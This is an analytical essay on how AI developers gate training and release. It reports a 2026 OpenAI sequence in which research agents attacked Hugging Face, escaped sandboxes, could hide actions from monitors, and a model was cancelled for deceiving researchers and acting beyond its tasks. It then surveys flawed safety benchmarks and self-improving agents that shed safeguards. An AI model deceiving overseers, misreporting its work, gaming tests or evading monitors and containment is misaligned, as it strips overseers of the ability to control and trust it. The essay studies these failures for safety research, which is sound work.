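| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by delivering a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
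| Needed during development | Security controls | Security controls, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Needed before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |

OpenAI makes two judgements, as Anthropic does under its policy. Testers first look for dangerous abilities in a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. They treat the results as a lower bound because other people may later draw out stronger abilities. If the model crosses a threshold, the company then judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, though the framework sets no numerical standard for this. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

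The Critical level also triggers a nearly automatic pause. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any. It also had no Critical models, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, largely because of competition. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, which applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. The last condition is weaker than it looks because it sets OpenAI's minimum relative to a careless competitor's safeguards.

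### Five halts

OpenAI stopped training, internal use or a planned release five times in about three months.

| When | What stopped | What triggered it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model for long-running tasks | Failures during limited internal use | New tests based on those failures, alignment work, closer monitoring |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Stronger isolation of research environments, wider monitoring |
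| Until 28 August | The largest planned training run | The same attack, together with rapid progress in capability | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | A redesigned environment, attacks on it by OpenAI's own agents, repairs |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

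In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several models meant only for internal research, not for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In July, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on one of these models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra was not involved, but this claim is narrower than it sounds. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, at least one of the models that attacked OpenAI itself on 19 July belonged to the Astra class, though it was not the version intended for the public.

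OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, customers were fairly well protected, but an unreleased model with serious hacking ability was running without protections that the released models had.

The August pause was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes smaller training runs that continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. Some of this work was necessary, because a developer that stops everything can't collect the evidence it needs to restart, but capability could still rise through the work that continued.

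By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It restarted the largest run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, and formally designated Astra Critical four days later.

Read literally, the 2025 framework called for a halt to all development once a model was Critical, until OpenAI had a Critical standard. OpenAI never halted all development. It may already have had a standard in early August, or it may have thought the rule applied only after a formal designation. The second reading would make the rule much weaker, because OpenAI decides when to designate a model Critical. A rule that took effect as soon as OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level would be harder to postpone.

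It is also unclear how much evidence OpenAI required before restarting training. The company refers to higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment, but *Path to Astra* does not specify a result the environment had to achieve.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI published much more about its decision to release the model. It ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. The score was hard to interpret because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

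The evidence on safeguards had to cover both malicious users and the model's own behaviour. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But people can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting past Astra's refusals would be about 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The release therefore also relied on separate classifiers that block requests, monitoring across conversations and stricter treatment of risky accounts.

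To test the model's own behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack and added tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. The safeguards only monitored the model during this test, so the result reflects what the model tends to do, which a capability threshold does not measure. The result is good evidence against a repeat of the July attack, but weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not yet seen. Its strength also depends on the number of trials.

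OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September. It also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorized. OpenAI warned customers that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Eleven days in September

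The second training pause began less than three weeks after the release. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company moved frontier training and evaluation into an offline environment with several layers of isolation, then had its strongest models try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents discovered previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents OpenAI had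 isolated them from. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

This is better evidence than a list of new precautions, because somebody tried to defeat them. But OpenAI concluded only that the agents had no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors noticing, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune. Agents might still have a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, in which case safety depends on the monitors and on how fast staff respond.

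An outside review gives some reason to doubt the monitors. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

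Finding and repairing flaws also does not show how many are left. Two teams that search independently can estimate this. If one finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. It has probably found about 40% of all the flaws too, so its 8 suggest a total of about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. Copies of the same model would make poor teams because they are likely to miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

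The test results also go out of date. OpenAI's tests in September used its strongest models, so they could show only that systems of about that ability had trouble getting out unnoticed. Training makes the models inside more capable, so the company has to repeat the tests as they improve. This is again the problem of a weaker overseer supervising a stronger model, although here the overseer has the advantage of designing the environment that contains it.

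### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar account from *The New York Times*. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

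Of the five halts, this is the clearest example of a gate that worked before anything went wrong outside the company. An attack and an escape had prompted the two pauses in training. This time, a behaviour test stopped a model that people expected to be a major improvement, particularly at working without supervision. Deception and unauthorized action are more dangerous in a model that can work unsupervised, so a modest decline in behaviour could outweigh a large gain in skill.

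The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had given a similar problem as one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with GPT-6. But it would have failed a relative standard that required every release to be at least as honest as the last.

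thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the challenge grows with capability and the tests become more misleading. GPT-6.2 did show more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A gate that only asks for the same score as last time will not pick up that kind of decline.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. For that category, the 2025 framework lists only security controls at High and reserves further safeguards for Critical. One sign of the Critical level is a pace at which the progress from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model would take four weeks. A three-week safety test would then last three quarters of a generation. That pace must also continue for several months, and if OpenAI waited three months to confirm it, about three more generations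 would pass. The framework therefore also has an earlier indicator, a research agent better than human scientists, and the rule will depend heavily on recognising it in time.

### Limiting access and limiting capability

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, to more people or with more capabilities, where each step depends on the results of the last. OpenAI released Astra to the public with strong refusals on cybersecurity, and gave its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. A programme called Daybreak Blue was then to extend those functions to more people working on defence.

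These steps limited access to the model's capabilities without reducing them. Testers and ordinary customers use a model with the same abilities, but the company gives them different levels of access to those abilities. OpenAI's framework calls one version of this "trust-based access" and says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. This approach is commercially attractive and helps defenders, but restrictions on customers don't protect against a thief who has copied the model or against the model's own conduct inside the company.

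OpenAI's staged release of the text-writing model GPT-2 in 2019 did limit capability. In February of that year the company published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce spam and false news. It released the next two sizes in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each stage therefore provided evidence about a less capable model than the one released next. OpenAI also published the models' parameters, so it could not take a version back, whereas with Astra it can suspend an account or withdraw a function. The delay in releasing GPT-2 had limited effect, since two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the largest model in August 2019.

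A limited release stage is most useful for finding faults that are too rare for laboratory tests but common enough to matter. If 200 testers each give a model 10 tasks a day for two weeks, it completes 28,000 tasks. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in that time, but one that occurs once in a million has less than a 3% chance. After a general release with 10 million tasks a day, the rarer fault would occur about ten times daily. Even when a fault appears during testing, someone has to notice it. A company that picks testers because it trusts them also learns very little about what malicious users will do.

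Releasing a model in stages inside the company can reveal problems earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case, in which limited use by staff exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, gave users more visibility and control, and then restored limited access. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment test that the model had to pass before more staff could use it.

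None of these release stages would have caught the model behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it did its damage during research, before release was considered, and the outsiders it harmed were not users. While a model is still in training, the developer has to rely on the container and the monitoring around it, because even the narrowest release comes too late.

### Safety cases for training

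In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training runs, an earlier point than usual. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used, as a way to justify deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers also use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including to train and fine-tune.

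A safety case for training is harder to make because the developer cannot test a system that does not exist yet. The argument has to combine a forecast of the model's capabilities with evidence about the environment where it will run. For example, the developer might claim that no agent in the training run will affect anything outside that environment. To support this claim, the developer would estimate how likely an agent is to find a way out, how likely the monitors are to miss it, and how likely staff are to respond too late.

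With invented figures of 10%, 5% and 10%, the chance of an uncontained escape is 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 1.5% per run. Over 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape rises to about 25%, even though the risk from a single run may look acceptable. Writing the argument out like this also shows which figure new evidence affects. The September incident and the agents' break-outs bear on the first figure, and the METR and Redwood findings bear on the second.

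The forecast may also prove wrong during training. A safety case for training would therefore need to specify the highest capability level it covers and include tests during the run to show when the model has passed that level. OpenAI's framework already provides for testing a model partway through development if forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release.

Much of this stage falls outside existing legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies to models it has released but only in some cases to models it uses internally. Outsiders can still assess internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. A safety-case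 requirement would go further if OpenAI could not start the run until someone outside the company had accepted the argument. If OpenAI reviewed its own case, it would still have to state its assumptions before the run, but the same people as in August and October would decide whether to start.

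## What the safety measures measure, and whether they stay valid

Proposals to let AI capability grow only while safety holds use five kinds of measure: growth in capability, the system's goals, its conformity to a specification, its observed behaviour, and any loss of performance. For each measure, some further assumption must hold before we can conclude from a pass that the system is safe.

| Kind of measure | Case | Who or what measures | Standard | Response to failure | What a pass assumes |
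|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Yudkowsky's counter | A module in the program | At most 50,000 improvements since a programmer last approved the system | Self-improvement stops | The programmer would notice anything wrong |
| Growth | Turchin's ceiling | Developers | Roughly the ability of ten people | Developers build nothing stronger | The barriers hold any system below the ceiling |
| Growth | Conitzer's off switch | The AI, by reaching the switch or failing to | Too weak to leave the inner sandbox | The AI shuts itself down | The AI wants to be shut down |
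| Goals | Gödel machine | The system's proof searcher | Proof that a rewrite raises expected utility | The old code stays | The formula covers everything people care about, and the axioms are true |
| Goals | GOLEM | A fixed evaluator, using the system's forecasts | A higher expected score on the original goal | The old program stays | The forecasts are accurate |
| Specification | Provable safety | A proof checker | Valid proof that the system obeys the specification | The system does not run | The specification and world model omit no serious harm |
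| Specification | Scrivens's verifier | An automatic check | The change stays within a known safe distance | The change is discarded | The starting point and the distance are right |
| Behaviour | Containment | Researchers | No harmful acts in the container | The system stays inside | It would act the same way outside |
| Behaviour | Chains of overseers | The previous system, with or without people | The overseer's approval | People start again | The overseer can detect its successor's faults |
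| Behaviour | Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | Company staff | No dangerous ability, or adequate safeguards | Stronger safeguards, delay or, in some cases, a pause | Tests reveal what the model can do and tends to do |
| Performance | Statistical Gödel Machine and TRUST | An automatic test of task scores | Evidence of a gain, or of no large loss | The old agent stays | Harm lowers the score |
| Performance | SAHOO | An index of changes in the output | Drift of at most 0.44 | Revision stops | Changes in output reflect changes in alignment |

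In nearly every row, the developer or the system itself takes the measurements. The growth measures are easy to apply because they don't include harm at all.

### What a usable measure needs

Suppose a company judges its office agent by counting how often the agent exceeds its permissions in 1,000 test tasks. This count must meet four requirements before the company can rely on it.

It must cover the harms that matter. An agent that sends a false report to the right person has exceeded no permission.

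A safety measure must also measure something other than capability. A new version of the agent may overstep its permissions less often only because it understands the rules better. That is an improvement, but the company has learned nothing about what the agent does when it understands a rule and would gain by breaking it.

The count must keep its meaning as the agent changes. If the old agent had a clean record with payments only because it could not use the payment system, the same record would mean something different for a successor that can. Chen and colleagues sort research on self-improvement by what a system improves and by who validates the improvement. They point out that neither classification shows whether the criterion for improvement is still the right one.

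Finally, behaving better must be the only way the agent can influence the count. An agent that can edit the log or recognise the test could influence it without behaving better. Chen and colleagues report a similar problem, in which systems that train on their own judgements learn to exploit the judge.

### Drift under a relative standard

The small losses that a relative standard allows can add up to a large one. If a gate allows a 1% loss at each step, a system that passes 50 times in a row may keep only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its original score.

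Small losses are also much harder to detect. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a 1% loss lowers this to 94.05%. Testers would need about 7,000 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. After 50 such losses, the model refuses only 57.5%, and about 20 requests per version would be enough. Comparing each version with the original system, as a harm test for TRUST would have to, therefore takes far less data than comparing it with the previous version.

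That comparison helps only if the loss appears in the tests. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied a case where it does not. They gave an agent four written safeguards against using another person's login details. With the main model they tested, either of two safeguards was enough on its own. One named the owner of each saved login, and the other told the agent to check that the login belonged to the person making the request. Deleting one had almost no measurable effect while the other remained, but it left the agent with less protection if something else went wrong.

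An experiment by So and colleagues ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, every proposed change deleted a safeguard, so the experiment shows what the gates let through, not how often an agent would propose such changes. In one set of 27 loops, a greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the task score, let through 48% of the deletions, while a gate that required a statistically significant gain let through 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended with harm above the permitted 5%, and none of the six loops with the significance test did.

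The tests gave no early warning. In this set, three kinds of gate that checked only task success accepted 32 deletions that still left the agent adequately protected. The test batches for those decisions included 114 tasks where the agent could have misused a login, and none showed any new harm.

The significance test worked because these safeguards had little effect on task success. In a second environment, a simulated computer-operations service, the agent had only three steps per task, and obeying the safeguards used up those steps. It completed 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards really did improve the score here, so the significance test correctly detected an improvement, and seven of 12 loops lost their protection.

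More data made this worse. When one safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six agents stayed protected under a gate that used 20 tasks per decision, but all six lost their protection when it used 40. Larger samples would have the same effect on the Statistical Gödel Machine or TRUST if their scores did not count harm, because a gate that detects gains more reliably also detects the gain from removing a safeguard that lowers task success.

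The lost protection can matter later, when a company moves its prompts and rules to a different model. One agent lost three safeguards while a gate checked for harm in every relevant task, but it still misused logins in only 2.5% of runs. With the same instructions, a weaker model misused logins in 57.5% of runs, and two stronger models did so in 5% or fewer.

The central result of So and colleagues is that an agent with two sufficient safeguards and an agent with one can behave identically until the last safeguard fails. They found two remedies. Developers can forbid the agent to edit its safety instructions, or they can test each new version with one safeguard removed at a time and accept it only if the rest still prevent harm. Of their 177 registered predictions, 113 held and 49 failed, but the central result does not depend on a statistical model.

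### Whether safety scores are capability scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, asked how many safety benchmarks mainly measure capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on those benchmarks. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one reverses the other.

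| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
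| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. They called it "safetywashing" when developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

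A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be accurate, since more capable models may really repeat fewer myths. But a gate that used TruthfulQA would tend to approve each more capable model, and its approval would not show whether the developer's safety work had contributed anything. A low correlation is not enough to make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledged, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

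How testers calculate a score can determine what it measures. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always gives 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, are 0.24 and 0.05, because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. In the 2024 study, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for Brier scores but only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

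In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and kept 48 after removing those with saturated or unreliable results. Benchmarks that shared a capability label, such as reasoning, generally ranked models similarly. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content, often agreed only weakly, and some pairs had zero or negative correlations. A model may therefore score well on one refusal test and poorly on another.

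Scores on some safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other safety benchmarks. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

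They do not treat weak agreement between tests as proof that the tests are bad, because safety may have many parts that need not improve together. Their results for refusal support this. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single score that rewarded refusal would hide this drawback.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for agents and found a score that a model could earn without judging anything. R-Judge asks a model to label 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (how many of the records it labels unsafe really are) with recall (how many of the unsafe records it finds). A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

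F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Giving the same answer for every record scored higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A score that weighted safe and unsafe records equally would give this constant answer 0.5, no better than guessing.

The same audit compared 18 models on three benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, but worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. A model that attempts every harmful task but meets only 20% of the grading criteria would get a safety score of 0.8. A successor that also attempts every task but meets 70% of the criteria would score 0.3. The successor is more dangerous, so a gate should reject it, but the older model scored well only because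 it failed at the tasks, even though it refused none of them.

Among 21 models in the audit, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. In a larger group of 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16, but the data were insufficient to tell whether the relationship had really changed. A developer cannot assume that a benchmark independent of capability in one generation of models will be independent in the next.

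Even a valid test stops being useful when nearly every model passes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three datasets in HELM Safety, a widely used benchmark collection. Many benchmarks also lack evidence that they measure what they claim to. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any such evidence, and only 16% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models.

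### Safety loss in agents that improve themselves

A benchmark usually tests one version of a model. Since 2025, researchers have also tested agents before and after they improve themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. None of the processes it tested had a safety gate, so the results show what can happen when agents improve only their performance.

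Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve software problems for three rounds and save the strategies that worked. They then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the saved strategies as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

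Another system rearranged its workflow over 20 rounds to get better at ordinary programming. The final version made three attempts at each task and chose among them. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised it to 13.1%.

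Safety also declined at different speeds. In models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, it fell gradually over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then suddenly got worse between rounds 50 and 60, so a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing. The agent had given a refund to a customer who wasn't entitled to one, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. The timing is uncertain because Shao and colleagues used only ten test queries per check, and an agent that fails 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of passing all ten.

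A standard that compares each version of a model only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline in safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three families of models through 500 steps of self-improvement with two training methods. Refusal rates began at 96–99% and ended at about 70–75%. The average loss was about 0.05 percentage points per step, far too little for any ordinary test to detect from one step to the next. Most of the fall came in the first 200 steps, so an early comparison with the original model would have caught it.

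In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to show that self-improvement itself causes such failures. They built a simulated personal assistant with linked records of a fictional user's email, health, money and travel. The agent first did ordinary tasks and could change its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then blocked further changes and gave the same safety tests to this agent and to a copy that had never changed itself. For example, an agent rewarded for complete answers while helping the user prepare for a medical appointment might later give the user's employer far more health information than the employer needs.

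The agents that had changed themselves completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but they failed safety tests that the unchanged copies passed. These results do not show how common such failures are, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the changed one would fail. Testing a changed agent alongside an unchanged copy is still useful for a gate, because if the copy fails too, the fault probably lies in the underlying model, and undoing the latest change will not fix it.

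*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes self-improving agents that complete a task in an unsafe way and save the method as a reusable skill. A gate that tests only finished versions of the agent may miss the unsafe skill if none of its tests calls for it. Checking skills both when the agent saves them and when it uses them would cover more cases.

These studies rely heavily on refusal rates and on language models as judges, but refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety. Several of the agents were also weaker than the best current systems. Still, safety declined with several models and several ways of improving the agents, so developers should not assume that an agent will stay safe after changes unrelated to safety.

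### Tests that a system recognises

All of these experiments assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that this assumption can become less reliable during training. In an experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

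A model that knows it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. But if it does, a rise in awareness can look like progress on safety. Suppose a model causes harm in 10% of tasks when it doesn't know it is being tested, and in none when it does. At 2% awareness, testers measure a harm rate of 9.8%. At 20.6%, they measure 7.9%, so the model passes a relative standard even though it is exactly as harmful in use as before. At 90% awareness, they would measure 1%.

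Developers can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues that it is being tested. They can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test, then give that test less weight. This works only when the model writes down that it recognized the test.

Models' written reasoning has also been useful evidence about their behaviour. Das and colleagues found that agents reasoned differently about safety after changing themselves, and that a monitor reading this reasoning could prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. However, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This affects several safeguards, because developers use such reasoning to catch misconduct during use, explain test results and judge whether a model knew it was being tested.

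A weaker monitor can also make a model look safer. If an agent oversteps 10 times in 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of cases, the developer records 9. If a new model oversteps just as often but its reasoning is harder to follow, and the monitor catches only 60%, the developer records 6. The developer can correct for this by planting known violations in the records and measuring what share the monitor catches. At a 60% detection rate, six recorded violations suggest about ten real ones. This estimate is reliable only if the planted violations are about as hard to spot as the model's own.

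### Capability is hard to measure too

A developer might avoid these problems by measuring a model's capability and tightening safeguards as it rises. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, measures capability by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half the tasks that take skilled people four hours, its time horizon is four hours.

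Testers need enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon to find it. This becomes expensive as models improve, because someone has to build tasks that take a person days and measure how long people need for them. METR published three horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one, and did not consider them robust. If a rule required stricter safeguards above a fixed horizon, whether the model needed them would depend on which estimate the developer used.

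A few long tasks establish little about a model's horizon. If a test suite has eight tasks of about 20 hours each and a model completes four, the best estimate of its success rate at that length is 50%, which puts its horizon at about 20 hours. But with only eight results, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the horizon might be well below 20 hours or far above it.

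Capabilities can be hard to measure separately. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on knowledge benchmarks matched those on reasoning benchmarks about as closely as rankings on benchmarks with the same label matched each other. Mateusz's proposal for a safe zone requires developers to cap one capability while letting another rise. If the tests cannot measure the two separately, developers will not know whether a model has stayed inside the zone.

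Capability tests still have an advantage over tests of behavior, because completing a task shows that a model can do it, but behaving well in a test doesn't show that the model always will. The main danger is underestimating a model's ability, either because the testers failed to bring it out fully or because the model did not try.

### Several measures, outside evaluators and wide margins

Defenders of testing reply that several imperfect measures, like Turchin's weak barriers, can together catch most dangerous systems if their errors are independent. Outside evaluators can reduce the risk that a developer picks convenient tests, and a wide margin allows for error. Engineers make many dangerous technologies acceptably safe in this way.

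Some evidence suggests that different safety measures can support one another. In the audit of agent benchmarks, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, so it probably didn't just reflect their capability. However, both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so neither would reveal an agent that causes harm unasked.

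It is difficult to make safety tests independent of one another. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that format predicted agreement better than the concept the benchmarks were meant to measure. The effect was greatest for tests that used a language model as the judge. Five tests of that kind may therefore provide much less evidence than five independent ones. A better set would combine different methods, such as a language model judging the agent's answers, an automatic record of which files the agent changed, and a person inspecting a random sample.

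Yudkowsky's objection to Turchin's barriers applies here too, since adding tests will not catch systems that recognise every test and behave well during it. An outside evaluator doesn't help with these systems unless it uses evidence they cannot recognise or influence. It also needs enough access and time to gather that evidence, and enough authority for its verdict to matter.

Margins work well against random error and slow decline. If a company can tolerate ten violations per 1,000 tasks, it might release an agent only when tests find no more than two. Apart from chance variation, the agent could then commit violations up to five times as often in use as in tests without exceeding the limit. That margin is too small if violations are ten times as frequent in use, and the company can learn the true ratio only by watching real use, which is too late for harms too serious to allow even once.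 A margin also gives little protection against an abrupt change like the customer-service agent's, where the score stayed steady until the agent learned the wrong lesson.

The reply is therefore most convincing when a system changes slowly, its possible harms are reversible, and developers keep comparing it with a fixed original version on tests it has not learned to recognise. It is weakest when a system improves itself quickly and can affect its own evaluation. Developers of such a system can still test its safeguards directly, as So and colleagues did, by removing one safeguard inside a container and checking whether the others prevent the harm.
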